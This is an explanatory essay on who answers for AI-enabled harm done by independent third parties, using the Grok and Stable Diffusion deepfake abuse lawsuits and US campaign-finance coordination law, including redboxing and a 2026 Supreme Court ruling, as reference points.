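# Who answers for AI harm done through an independent third party

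## How AI harm reaches victims through a separate party

A company that trains an AI model seldom deals with everyone who uses it. It may sell access to app makers or publish the model for anyone to download, and the eventual users are strangers who do not work for the company and whose businesses it does not own. Some of them use the model to injure others, which raises the question of whether the company should answer for the injury. Courts and legislatures have long faced the same kind of question about employers and contractors, websites and their users, and candidates and the outside groups that advertise for them.

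A proposed class action in California now raises this issue about AI. Three teenagers from Tennessee filed it on 16 March 2026 in the federal court in San José against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot and the image generator Grok Imagine. (The company changed its name to SpaceXAI in July.) Their lawyers, Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues (2026), give the plaintiffs' account in *Class Action Complaint*. In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user warned one of the girls that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her. He had allegedly made them with AI from ordinary photographs, including one from homecoming and one from a yearbook. A Discord server held images and videos of at least 18 other girls. Police arrested the alleged perpetrator later that month, and an investigator told the family that he had traded the files on Telegram for sexual material of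 other minors.

He used a phone app, which the plaintiffs do not name, rather than Grok itself or the same company's social network, X, as Huo (2026) reported in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Police told one girl's mother that the app ran on xAI's technology. The plaintiffs conclude that the app's makers had licensed Grok or otherwise bought access to it. They also conclude that xAI deliberately sold to such middlemen, many of them abroad, so that it could collect the money and "attempt to outsource the liability".

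These are all allegations. The outsourcing theory depends on the claim that the app was a customer of xAI, which the complaint makes on "information and belief", the phrase a plaintiff uses to plead a fact she believes but can't yet prove. To show that xAI sells to image apps, the lawyers cite its launch of the Grok Imagine API on 28 January 2026. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to another's.) The launch is evidence that xAI does this kind of business, but it came about a month after the alleged perpetrator's arrest and can't explain how this app got access in 2025.

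### The July amendment

In July 2026 the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generator. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the plaintiffs now also say that the app in the Tennessee case relied on Stability AI's tools.

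That addition complicates the original story, because an app can use more than one model and both companies' tools may have played a part. But if Stable Diffusion alone generated a given picture, xAI did not make it, and the outsourcing theory does not apply to that picture. A victim who sees only the finished image usually cannot tell which model made it, so the plaintiffs may need the app's records or the perpetrator's phone to connect each image with a model.

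The case against Stability AI differs because its models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the company's involvement. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' two law firms, says Stability AI trained early versions on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material. It also says the company strengthened its restrictions in a later version, found that version less popular and removed the restrictions from the next. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* includes passages in which the plaintiffs argue that Stability AI could foresee the consequences, and that a group of "nudify" apps (apps that undress people in photographs) was built on its models. Stability AI told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and called any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong". xAI did not respond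 to requests for comment.

The two new plaintiffs' accounts involve no outside app. A stepfather allegedly used Grok directly to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of Jane Doe 4 at age 11. A classmate's adult relative allegedly did the same with a picture from Jane Doe 5's eighth-grade graduation. Jane Doe 4 also complains about xAI's later report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the body to which US internet companies must report such material. Her lawyers say the one report xAI sent left out both the generated images and the user's IP address.

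The case was still at the pleading stage when the plaintiffs amended their complaint. Both versions contain allegations, not court findings.

The March version contains 13 claims. Three are brought under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual abuse material sue for their actual damages or a fixed $150,000. They accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing such material. A fourth claim accuses it of benefiting from a trafficking venture. Two are brought under California statutes, one on the commercial use of a person's likeness and one on unfair competition. Two more challenge Grok's design, one in strict liability and the other in negligence. The other five are negligent undertaking (taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly), negligence per se (breaking a safety statute, in this case one that imposes a duty to report), negligent and intentional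 infliction of emotional distress, and public nuisance.

Few of the 13 claims depend on someone else's wrongdoing. The trafficking claim does so explicitly, but in nearly all the others the plaintiffs accuse xAI of its own wrongdoing, even though another person chose the photographs and asked for the images. They can frame the case this way because they say the images were created on xAI's servers. Martin and colleagues argue that the photographs were lawful when they reached those servers and became unlawful only when the model altered them there.

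### The wider Grok episode

The Tennessee images predate the events that made Grok notorious. On 24 December 2025, xAI opened Grok's image editing to all users of X. Anyone could tag Grok under another person's photograph and ask for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly. Within days, large numbers of users were asking for images of women and children in bikinis, and then in even less clothing. On 8 January 2026, xAI limited the function to paying subscribers.

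The best-known figure for the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse. It estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center took a random sample of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and used a statistical model to estimate that about 65% of the total were sexualised. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and arrived at a more cautious figure of at least 1.8 million out of 4.4 million over nine days. Both figures appear in a separate *Class Action Complaint* (Rios, 2026).

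Many of the estimated 3 million sexualised images showed adults in swimwear, so the figure is not a count of unlawful images. The estimate covers images Grok made for people who asked it directly, so it doesn't measure how many reach victims through outside apps, which is the route the Tennessee plaintiffs describe.

Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned X, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex*. St. Clair had sued xAI in January over images of herself, and the company sued her in return over its terms of service.

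Rios's complaint is part of another class action, which began in the same court on 23 January 2026 and is separate from the Tennessee case. It now has four plaintiffs. Three use X and say that Grok altered their photographs and posted the results there. The fourth says that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* reports that xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the case and move it to Texas, where X's terms direct its users to sue. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California federal judge has since refused both requests in what appears to be the same suit. The ruling does not decide whether xAI is liable, and it does not affect the Tennessee case.

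### The chain from developer to victim

Four parties matter in most of these disputes. The developer trains the model and supplies it to others. The deployer puts the model into a product or service, such as a phone app. The user asks the product for something, and the victim is harmed by what the user does with the answer. One company can be both developer and deployer, as xAI is when Grok answers a request on X. In the Tennessee plaintiffs' account, the developer is xAI or Stability AI, the deployer is the unnamed app, and the user is the alleged perpetrator. Discord, Telegram and the other services on which he shared the files are intermediaries, which carry or host what other people make.

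A downstream party is a deployer or user who does the harmful act and whom the upstream party neither owns nor employs. It may be a company that built its business on digitally undressing people, or one that runs a general photo editor that a few customers abuse. Legislators can directly target app makers that sit between the upstream party and the user, as Minnesota did with a new law against "nudify" apps. Lieff Cabraser (July 2026) mentioned the law in a note on the suit.

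A developer has much more control over how its model is used when it supplies the model through an API than when it releases the weights. With an API, the model stays on the developer's machines. The user uploads a photograph to an app and types a request, the app passes both on, the developer's servers generate the picture, and the app returns it to the user. Each time, the developer can screen the request, check the picture, keep a record or cut off the customer. Martin and colleagues argue that developers of closed models have a strong commercial reason to work this way, because a copy given to a customer could spread and destroy the model's value. The developer of an open-weight model does give out copies, so it generally can't see what people ask for, and users can remove the model's restrictions far more easily.

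The developer usually has a contract with the app's operator, and the operator has one with the user, but the victim often has no contract with any of them. A girl whose yearbook photograph ends up in such an app hasn't agreed to any terms or bought anything, so any right she has against the developer must normally come from the general law on injuries or from a statute.

### Kinds of liability

One way lawyers classify a defendant's possible responsibility is by who committed the wrong. Under direct liability, a party answers for its own breach of duty, even if another person's act completed the harm. Under secondary liability, it answers for a wrong that someone else committed.

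The other distinction is whether liability requires fault. Most liability does, and the fault can be intention, recklessness or carelessness (negligence). Under strict liability, a party can be liable even if it took every reasonable care. Together, the two distinctions give four combinations.

| | Requires fault by the defendant | Requires no fault by the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct liability | Negligence: a developer releases an image model without reasonable testing | Strict product liability: a company sells a defective product, however careful it was |
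| Secondary liability | Contributory liability: a supplier knowingly helps a customer to commit a wrong | Vicarious liability: an employer answers for what an employee does on the job |

The Tennessee suit makes two design claims against xAI, one for negligence and one for strict liability. In the negligence claim, the plaintiffs say that xAI owed a duty of care, knew or should have known of the danger, and built a less safe product than a reasonable company would have built. The strict liability claim doesn't require them to show fault. In it, they say that Grok was less safe than people expect when they use it in an intended or foreseeable way, and that safer designs existed. Under both claims, they must still show that the defect caused the injury.

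An independent wrongdoer helps the defendant most on causation. A developer facing a direct claim can argue that the user's act was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that breaks the legal chain between the developer's conduct and the harm. A stranger's deliberate crime is a natural candidate. Plaintiffs usually answer that the defendant should have expected exactly that kind of crime, and much of the March complaint is meant to support that answer. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that an image model able to make sexual pictures of adults cannot be kept from making them of children, and that xAI's decision-makers knew this. If a court accepts both claims, it is less likely to treat the perpetrator's act as a superseding cause. But the first claim is technical, and xAI will probably contest it with experts.

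### Why victims look upstream

Suing the person who did the harm often does little for the victim. He may be anonymous. He may live in a country where a US judgment is hard to enforce, and so may the company behind the app. He may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court might award. Even an arrest does not always help. The alleged perpetrators in this litigation were people close to the victims or to their classmates, and police found them, but Jane Doe 4's stepfather killed himself two days after he was charged, which ended any prospect of a trial.

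Plaintiffs also want changes that only the developer can make. A judgment against one user does not stop the next one, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, a change to it or its filters reaches every app that depends on it. Copies already downloaded stay as they are. Vanessa Baehr-Jones, one of the lawyers, told Huo that the aim was to change how AI companies decide about sexual content, so that permitting it no longer makes business sense. Suing the developer also lets many victims join one class action, where thousands of suits against individual users would not be possible.

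These are good reasons to want an upstream defendant, but they don't show that the upstream party did anything wrong. The law does not make a car maker pay for a hit-and-run just because it is easier to find than the driver and has more money. A developer that must pay for every misuse may also raise its prices or refuse lawful requests, and honest users, who are the majority, will bear part of that burden. So the case for holding a developer liable has to rest on some fact about its own position or conduct, as well as on the victim's need.

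### Three test cases

Real litigation mixes disputed facts with disputed principles. Three invented cases, with the facts fixed, make the principles easier to compare.

In the "licensed app" case, a developer sells access to its image model through an API for 5 cents an image. An independent company abroad builds an app on the model, and the app's users make 2 million images a month. Of these, 20,000 (1%) are unlawful sexual images of real people. The developer receives $100,000 a month from the app, including $1,000 from the unlawful images. Every image passes through the developer's servers. The developer's terms forbid the unlawful images, and no employee looks at individual pictures. The case resembles the Tennessee plaintiffs' allegations against xAI, except that there is no doubt about which model the app used.

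In "the downloaded model", a developer publishes a free open-weight image model. A stranger downloads it, trains it further until its safeguards no longer work, and makes unlawful sexual images of a real person on a home computer. The developer earns nothing directly from the stranger, though it may gain reputation or customers from the model's popularity. It cannot see the images or recall the copy, but it could decide how to train the model and whether to release it.

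In "The supporter's video," an outside group uses a commercial AI tool shortly before an election to make a false video in which a candidate appears to confess to something that never happened. The video helps the rival candidate, whose campaign neither owns nor pays the group. Two parties besides the group could gain from the video: the developer, which supplied the tool and earns a trivial amount from one video, and the rival candidate, who supplied nothing but may win office. The fact most likely to matter is how much the group and the campaign dealt with each other beforehand, which can be varied.

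### Six possible grounds

Six kinds of fact might justify making the upstream party answer in cases like these:

- Coordination: the upstream party planned the harmful act with the downstream party, or dealt with it so closely that the law should treat the act as partly its own.
- Control: it had the right or the practical power to direct the downstream party or to stop the harm.
- Knowledge and intent: it knew what the downstream party was doing, or wanted it to happen, and helped anyway.
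- Benefit: it took money or some other advantage from the harmful act.
- Authorship: the harmful image, video or text is its own creation, and it did more than carry what somebody else had made.
- Design: it built or released the system in a way that left a foreseeable misuse easier than it needed to be.

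## When outside campaign spending counts as coordinated

US election law has the most detailed legal test for coordination. A candidate often gains from advertisements she neither paid for nor ordered. If an outside group made the advertisement by itself, federal law does not hold the candidate responsible for it. If she and the group worked on it together, the law treats the group's payment as a contribution to her campaign. A person may give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, while independent spending has no limit.

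### Why the law separates the two

Congress wrote the modern campaign finance limits after the 1972 presidential election. The Nixon administration had decided not to raise price supports for milk, but it reversed itself after aides told dairy producers to reaffirm a $2 million pledge to the president's campaign. Justice Elena Kagan retells the episode in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026). In 1974 Congress capped what a donor could give a candidate at $1,000 per election. It also capped what people and groups could spend on their own to influence a federal election.

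In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the caps on contributions and struck down most of the caps on spending, partly because the two kinds of cap affect speech differently. Bailey (2026) explains in *Redboxing, Reverse Redboxing, and Buckley* that the justices saw a contribution as a symbolic act that expresses the same support whether the donor gives $1 or $1 million. Somebody else then turns the money into political argument. A cap on spending directly reduces how much a person can say and how many people will hear it.

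The rest was about corruption. A large contribution can buy a favour. The justices thought independent spending would work less well as a bribe, because an advertisement made without the candidate's advice may not help her much, and because a spender and a candidate who haven't dealt with each other have had less chance to strike a bargain.

Neither point holds if the donor can pay the campaign's bills. A donor who has already given the maximum could ask the campaign manager which advertisement she wants next and buy it. The *Buckley* Court therefore let Congress treat "prearranged or coordinated expenditures" as "disguised contributions". Under the statute, spending counts as a contribution if the spender cooperates or consults with the candidate, or acts at the candidate's request or suggestion.

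This distinction became much more important in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that corporations could spend without limit on elections if they did so independently. A federal appeals court then held, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, that a group that only spends independently may accept donations of any size. These rulings led to the super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't contribute to candidates. A super PAC that coordinates an advertisement with a campaign makes an illegal contribution, however little the advertisement costs.

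Outside groups spent about $2.1 billion on the 2012 election and more than $3.3 billion on the 2020 election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The Illusion of Independence* (2023). The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules, also reports that the top 100 individual donors have supplied 66% to 77% of super PAC money in every election cycle since 2010.

### The three-part test

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces these laws. It defines coordination for advertisements and similar messages in a federal regulation, 11 CFR 109.21 (*What is a “coordinated communication”?*). To count as coordinated, a message must meet a payment test, a content test and a conduct test, which lawyers call prongs.

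Suppose a super PAC spends $400,000 on a television ad praising a Senate candidate and runs it in her state three weeks before the general election. The ad meets the payment prong because someone other than the candidate, her committee or her party paid for at least part of it.

The content prong limits the rule to messages about elections. A message qualifies if it expressly urges people to elect or defeat a federal candidate, or if no reasonable person could read it any other way. It also qualifies if it republishes the campaign's own material or is an "electioneering communication", roughly a broadcast advertisement that names a candidate shortly before an election. A public message that names a Senate or House candidate also qualifies if it runs in the candidate's state or district within 90 days before the election. For presidential candidates, the period starts 120 days before a state's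 primary and lasts until the general election. The super PAC's advertisement easily meets this prong, whether a film crew or an AI tool made it.

That leaves conduct, and most disputes are about this prong. Any one of five kinds of dealing is enough.

| Conduct | What must happen | Does the exception for public sources apply? | Does the candidate receive a contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request or suggestion | The campaign asks for the message, or the payer proposes it and the campaign assents | No | Yes |
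| Material involvement | The campaign takes a material part in decisions about content, audience, medium, outlet, timing or size | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial discussion | The payer makes the message after a discussion in which the campaign conveyed plans or needs that were material to it | Yes | Yes |
| Common vendor | A firm that served the campaign in the previous 120 days works on the message and uses or passes on material information | Yes | Not from this alone |
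| Former employee or contractor | Someone who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days uses or passes on material information to the payer | Yes | Not from this alone |

"The campaign" in the table is shorthand for everyone the regulation covers, including political parties, a candidate's agents, and the opponent of the candidate named in the message. If a super PAC works with a candidate to plan an attack on that candidate's rival, it has coordinated with the candidate.

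When a campaign and an outside group share a vendor, the group's spending counts as coordinated through that vendor only if the vendor provided the campaign with one of nine services, such as polling, fundraising, choosing audiences or buying advertising slots. The vendor must also have then used or passed on information that mattered to the group's new message. Many political consultants work for several clients in one party, so a rule based only on sharing a vendor would catch a lot of ordinary business.

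Under the separate rule on republication, a group that pays to rebroadcast a campaign's video makes a contribution, unless an exception applies, because it is paying for the campaign's own message. But the campaign does not receive a contribution merely because it made the video. Only what the campaign does after first preparing the material counts under the standards on requests, involvement and discussion.

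Paragraph (e) requires neither agreement nor formal collaboration between the two sides. The regulation defines agreement as a "meeting of the minds" on any material part of the message, and formal collaboration as planned or systematically organised work. If the Senate candidate tells a super PAC's director over dinner that someone should run advertisements about a hospital closure, and the director does so, the group has acted on her suggestion even if he never replied. The test is therefore much broader than a conspiracy charge, for which a prosecutor has to prove an agreement.

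#### Public sources and firewalls

Two exceptions narrow the conduct prong. One covers information from public sources. If the super PAC learned from a newspaper that the candidate was struggling with older voters, it can use that fact, but hearing it from her pollster could make the advertisement coordinated. The FEC's guide *Coordinated communications* lists speeches, press releases and a candidate's website among the public sources. Under the text of the rule, this exception applies to every kind of conduct in the table except a request or suggestion.

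The other exception protects an organisation that has a firewall. A consulting firm can serve both a campaign and a super PAC if it keeps information from passing between the staff who work for each. It must put the firewall policy in writing, give it to every employee, consultant and client it affects, and implement it.

The firm loses the firewall's protection if "specific information indicates" that material information about the campaign's plans or needs reached the payer despite the firewall, or that someone used it. An email with the campaign's unpublished polling would be enough, but a suspicious resemblance between two sets of advertisements probably would not, since both teams might have read the same news. The people most likely to have specific information are inside the firm, so the protection is hard for an outsider to overcome.

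#### When only the payer is responsible

Paragraph (b)(2) separates the payer's responsibility from the candidate's. Suppose the Senate candidate's pollster leaves her campaign in August, joins the super PAC in September, and uses confidential polling to design the October advertisement. The advertisement is coordinated, and the super PAC has made an illegal contribution. But the candidate has not received a contribution and has nothing to report unless her side also requested the advertisement, took part in decisions about it, or had a substantial discussion with the group.

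The rule protects candidates from leaks they can't prevent, since a former employee may take information without anyone at the campaign knowing. The candidate still benefits from the advertisement, and more so because it uses her own campaign's research. Under federal law, then, her responsibility for an outsider's unlawful help depends on what she or her agents did, not on whether she benefited.

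### How campaigns and outside groups avoid the test

Campaigns use the exception for public sources to give instructions to outside groups, a practice called "redboxing". A campaign posts the instructions on its public website, traditionally in a red box. The text typically says what voters "need to know", which voters need to know it, and whether they should see it on television, online or in the mail. Some pages also supply "b-roll", stock footage of the candidate that a super PAC can edit into an advertisement. Anyone can read the page, but details such as media markets are useful mainly to groups that buy advertisements.

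NOTUS's *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races* gives several examples from 2026, including one involving James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Talarico posted that voters should hear about capped insulin costs, affordable drugs from Canada and his opposition to "puppet politicians". Lone Star Rising PAC, funded mainly by the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on an advertisement that used all three themes and the phrase "puppet politicians". Talarico had also written on his page that the most important markets to reach were San Antonio, Austin and Harlingen-McAllen. The advertisement ran in all three, and also in Dallas-Fort Worth, Houston and elsewhere.

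NOTUS found redboxes on the sites of more than a dozen Democrats in the closest congressional races and at least one Republican. Both parties' House campaign committees had them too. Five Democrats took theirs down after reporters asked about them.

Whether redboxing is legal depends on the request standard, because a redbox looks very much like a request and the exception for public sources doesn't cover requests. When the FEC adopted the standard in 2003, it explained that a request counts only if the campaign directs it to a select audience, so a post on a public web page doesn't count because it is addressed to everyone. Saurav Ghosh, a former FEC enforcement lawyer now at the Campaign Legal Center, objects that the law contains no express exception for coordination on public platforms. Sharma likewise argued in the Yale Law Journal note *Voters Need to Know* (2021) that redboxes facilitate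 unlawful contributions. But the Commission has kept to its reading, and in 2022 its members, including the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, dismissed the Center's complaint that a campaign and a super PAC had coordinated through social media.

#### What the 2022 study found

*Coordination in Plain Sight*, by Gabriel Foy-Sutherland and Ghosh in the Election Law Journal, identifies the federal candidates who used redboxing in the 2022 midterms and compares the super PAC spending that helped them with the spending that helped other candidates. More than 200 candidates redboxed, and they often benefited from super PAC spending "hundreds of times greater" than that for candidates who did not, according to Ghosh's summary for Campaign Legal Center, *Voters Need to Know that “Redboxing” Remains a Widespread Problem*.

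The count is good evidence that redboxes are common, but the spending gap is much weaker evidence that they attract money. Super PACs concentrate on close races, where candidates also have the most reason to post instructions. Candidates who are certain to win or lose often do without a redbox and receive almost no outside help. Candidates with redboxes would therefore receive many times more outside spending than those without, even if no super PAC ever read one. To measure the effect of redboxes, a researcher would need to compare similar candidates in similarly close races, or track how spending changed when a candidate added or removed a redbox for an unrelated reason.

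The evidence that redboxes affect the content of advertisements is better. *Check the (Red) Box*, from the newsletter oppofile, pairs a Democratic Party page attacking the Republican in an Ohio House race with an advertisement that House Majority PAC ran three weeks later. *Three Essays on Electoral Dynamics and Campaign Strategy* (2025), a University of Chicago dissertation, covers congressional races from 2012 to 2022 and finds that hundreds of them featured redboxing, supplied footage or shared vendors. It concludes that these methods are broadly effective at getting super PACs to run advertisements that closely follow the instructions or use the images.

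A super PAC's wording can match a candidate's page without being copied from it, since both may draw on her speeches. Groups also don't follow every instruction. Maura Sullivan, a House candidate in New Hampshire, asked for her name within the first five seconds of any advertisement, and the group Vote Vets didn't name her until the eleventh. But the same advertisement mentioned that she had waited tables in college, served in Iraq and would fight corruption, all of which were on her page. A redbox can help a candidate without increasing total spending if it turns a clumsy advertisement into the one she would have made.

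#### Friends, consultants and advice in the open

Some methods rely more on people than on websites. The Campaign Legal Center describes relatives and close allies who run super PACs, and candidates who are featured guests at super PAC fundraisers. A director who has known the candidate for 20 years may not need to ask what she wants, and a long acquaintance alone doesn't meet the conduct prong, which covers particular dealings.

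Ron DeSantis's 2024 presidential campaign took this further. Federal law barred him from moving the more than $80 million in his Florida accounts into his presidential campaign committee. Bailey describes how the aide who later became his first campaign manager chose the leaders of a super PAC, Never Back Down. The group started with $82.5 million that DeSantis had raised for his re-election as governor. It bought advertisements, and also paid for flights and organised campaign workers in early primary states such as Iowa. Its consultants published debate advice on their website, telling DeSantis to "take a sledgehammer" to his rival Vivek Ramaswamy.

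Bailey calls this "reverse redboxing" because the super PAC gave the instructions and the candidate followed them. The usual proposals against redboxing would do little about it, since they target instructions from a candidate to a super PAC.

### The canvassing opinion

Groups can also avoid the content prong. Every category in it except electioneering communications requires a "public communication". The FEC's definition of that term lists media such as broadcasting, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and paid internet advertising, but not doorstep conversations.

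In March 2024 the Commission applied this definition to a Texas group that planned to send paid canvassers to voters' homes and to consult candidates about the work. The Commission concluded in an advisory opinion that the canvassers' scripts and printed literature were not public communications, so the group could consult campaigns about them without making coordinated communications. An advisory opinion protects the group that asked for it and others in materially the same position. Presidential campaigns soon noticed the opinion, and Donald Trump's 2024 campaign relied on outside groups, including Elon Musk's America PAC, for much of its canvassing. A lawsuit filed in May 2026 challenges the opinion.

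The opinion follows the wording of the regulation, but it fits badly with the reasoning in *Buckley*. Canvassing is expensive, so a campaign that can tell an outside group which doors to knock on may benefit almost as much as if the group had given it the money. The Commission's defenders can reply that regulated groups are entitled to rely on the published definition without guessing what it should have covered, and that the Commission can amend the definition if it is too narrow.

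### An agency that rarely enforces the rule

The FEC told Congress in 2019 that it had not found probable cause to believe anyone had violated the coordination regulations in the nine years since *Citizens United*. It had found reason to investigate in one case, but then decided the violation was not worth pursuing. By the Campaign Legal Center's count, the Commission had still not penalised any outside group or campaign for a coordinated communication by 2023. One corporation did pay $187,500 in 2021 for a coordinated expenditure, after a Justice Department investigation uncovered the facts.

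This record probably means both that the Commission ignores violations and that campaigns with good lawyers can get what they want legally. In 2023 a federal judge found that the Commission had acted unreasonably when it refused even to find reason to believe that a group had coordinated with a state party. The group had provided services at the party's request and called the arrangement a "partnership".

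The Commission has been unable to enforce the rule since April 2025 because it has lacked the four members it needs for a quorum. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on 7 December that the Commission still had only two members. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and Greenwood thought it would probably confirm them. More than 300 enforcement cases had piled up by then, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties.

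Their confirmation would restore the quorum but not necessarily enforcement. According to Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, four commissioners must agree to open an investigation or impose a penalty, so a four-member Commission would have to be unanimous. The statute allows private suits in some circumstances when the Commission fails to act.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

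Until this year, political parties faced separate limits on coordinated spending. A national party committee could spend between $65,300 and $130,600 in coordination with a House candidate, up to about $4.1 million with a Senate candidate in the largest states, and about $32.4 million with a presidential candidate. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down those limits 6–3 and overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld them.

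Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that campaign money may be restricted only to prevent "quid pro quo" corruption, an exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of it. Preventing donors from gaining influence, access or gratitude is not enough. The limits on parties served this purpose indirectly, by stopping donors from using a party to get around the limit on contributions to a candidate. Kavanaugh concluded that other laws already served that purpose. The limit on direct contributions remains, money that a donor directs to a candidate through a party still counts against it, and parties must disclose what they receive and spend. He added that most states let parties coordinate freely with their candidates and that no evidence of corruption by this route had emerged.

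Kagan's dissent explains how a donor could get around the limit without giving any such direction. A presidential candidate sets up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and 50 state parties. A donor may write it one check that covers the maximum for each member:

50 × $10,000 (state parties) + $44,300 (national party) + $7,000 (the candidate, for the primary and general elections) = $551,300

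The committee divides the money, and the state parties send most of their shares to the national party. In October 2020 the Alaska Republican Party received nearly $2.7 million from Trump Victory, one such committee, and passed the same sum to the Republican National Committee the same day. Without a limit on coordinated spending, the national party can use the money to pay the candidate's bills, so the donor has in effect given the candidate almost 80 times the legal maximum. Some of those bills involve little shared speech. In one instance from the case, a campaign produced its own advertisement and sent the invoice to the party, which replied, "Received. Will process".

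The justices disagreed about how far a third party's freedom of choice breaks the link between a donor and a candidate. Kavanaugh stressed that the party may spend the money on other races, so a donor who merely hopes it will help one candidate has not made a corrupt exchange. Kagan answered that everyone involved knows where the money is likely to go, and that the party has every reason to reward a candidate who raises so much of it. Her account of the transfers shows that donors' money can reach a candidate through the party. The majority's strongest reply is the experience of the states, but the lack of proven cases is weaker evidence because corrupt bargains are secret.

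The ruling leaves the rules for super PACs and other outside groups in place. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing limits on their coordinated spending, and that parties have an especially strong interest in working with their own candidates. A party can now design an advertisement with a candidate and pay the whole cost, while a super PAC that does the same still breaks the law. Kagan noted that the majority had left this rule alone, but warned that anyone who followed its recent decisions "might reasonably beware".

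### How broad the test should be

The free-speech case for a narrow test starts from the fact that a redbox is a candidate's own statement about her campaign, published on her own website. Sean Cooksey, a former Republican commissioner, told NOTUS that redboxing is legal and no threat to democracy, and that free speech is fundamental to democratic government. Bailey argues in more detail from *Buckley*, in which the Court gave especially strong protection to candidates' speech and struck down a limit on what they could spend on their own campaigns. A rule that treated public statements as evidence of an offence would give candidates a reason to say less to voters.

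A broad or vague test is also harder on some people than others. An incumbent can pay a lawyer to approve each conversation, but a first-time candidate may just avoid her supporters. An investigation can be a burden even if it ends without a penalty, since investigators may need both sides' private plans and messages.

Reformers have proposed treating common redbox phrases as coordination and making the accused side prove its independence. Bailey objects to both. Campaigns can replace a forbidden phrase within hours, much as groups in the 1990s avoided federal limits by leaving out explicit calls to vote for or against a candidate. Shifting the burden of proof would be harder to evade, but a candidate would then have to prove she had not worked with a group whose records she doesn't control.

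The reformers' best argument also comes from *Buckley*. The Court protected independent spending partly because it expected such spending to help candidates less than cash would. That expectation is wrong if the candidate can choose the message, the audience and the medium, and supply the footage. The outside group is then paying for her advertisement, even though the two have not spoken privately. The Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know About New Legislation to Prevent “Redboxing” in Campaigns* endorses a federal bill on this basis, and some cities have already passed their own rules.

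The Center also argues that unlimited spending gives wealthy donors too much influence and drowns out other voters. That argument can't support a new restriction under the Supreme Court's current decisions, which accept only the danger of corrupt exchanges as a reason to restrict spending. Evidence of weak enforcement is also unlikely to persuade the justices, because the majority held in June that if the government fails to enforce an existing rule, the remedy is to enforce it, not to restrict more speech.

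The reformers are right that redboxing gives the candidate much of the practical benefit of private coordination. It is less clear that redboxing creates the same opportunity for a corrupt bargain, because a candidate can use a public page to tell a super PAC what to broadcast without promising its donors anything in return. Those donors can still meet the candidate at a fundraiser, but a ban on redboxes would not prevent that.

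A more modest reform would keep the rule on requests and apply it to requests that are public only in form. Scott Singer, a Republican House candidate in Florida, published a memo on how voters "need to receive" positive information about him, and linked to it only from a thin line at the bottom of his website. The Commission could reasonably find that he meant it for a select audience. Talarico's page is harder to classify. Its list of media markets was useful mainly to people buying ads, but a voter might well want to know his views on the price of insulin.

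## Election deepfakes by outside groups and a coordination test for AI

In the 2026 midterms, candidates and outside groups used AI to make political advertisements on a large scale for the first time. Some were deepfakes, realistic images or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did. An outside group that publishes a deepfake may help a candidate who knew nothing about it, and may have made it with a commercial tool whose developer had never heard of the race.

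### How much AI advertising there was

The most detailed public count is in the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The researchers found ads through news reports, AI disclaimers, and AI visuals in the advertising they already track, and took a spending estimate for each ad from the tracking firm AdImpact. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports their October update.

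| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million | Not reported |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 73% |

Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the 220 ads and Democrats for 12%. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) attributes that later figure to Poynter, a journalism institute. The Wesleyan researchers had found less than $50,000 in spending for the whole 2024 cycle.

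Closer attention may explain some of that growth, but the jump is far too large for it to explain most of it. The totals also cover the cost of running any ad with detectable AI in it, not just deepfakes, so an invented street scene counts as much as an invented speech. Michael Franz, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches obvious deepfakes and misses subtler uses. The true share of AI ads without a disclaimer is probably higher than 73%, because a search finds labelled ads easily, while someone has to notice an unlabelled one.

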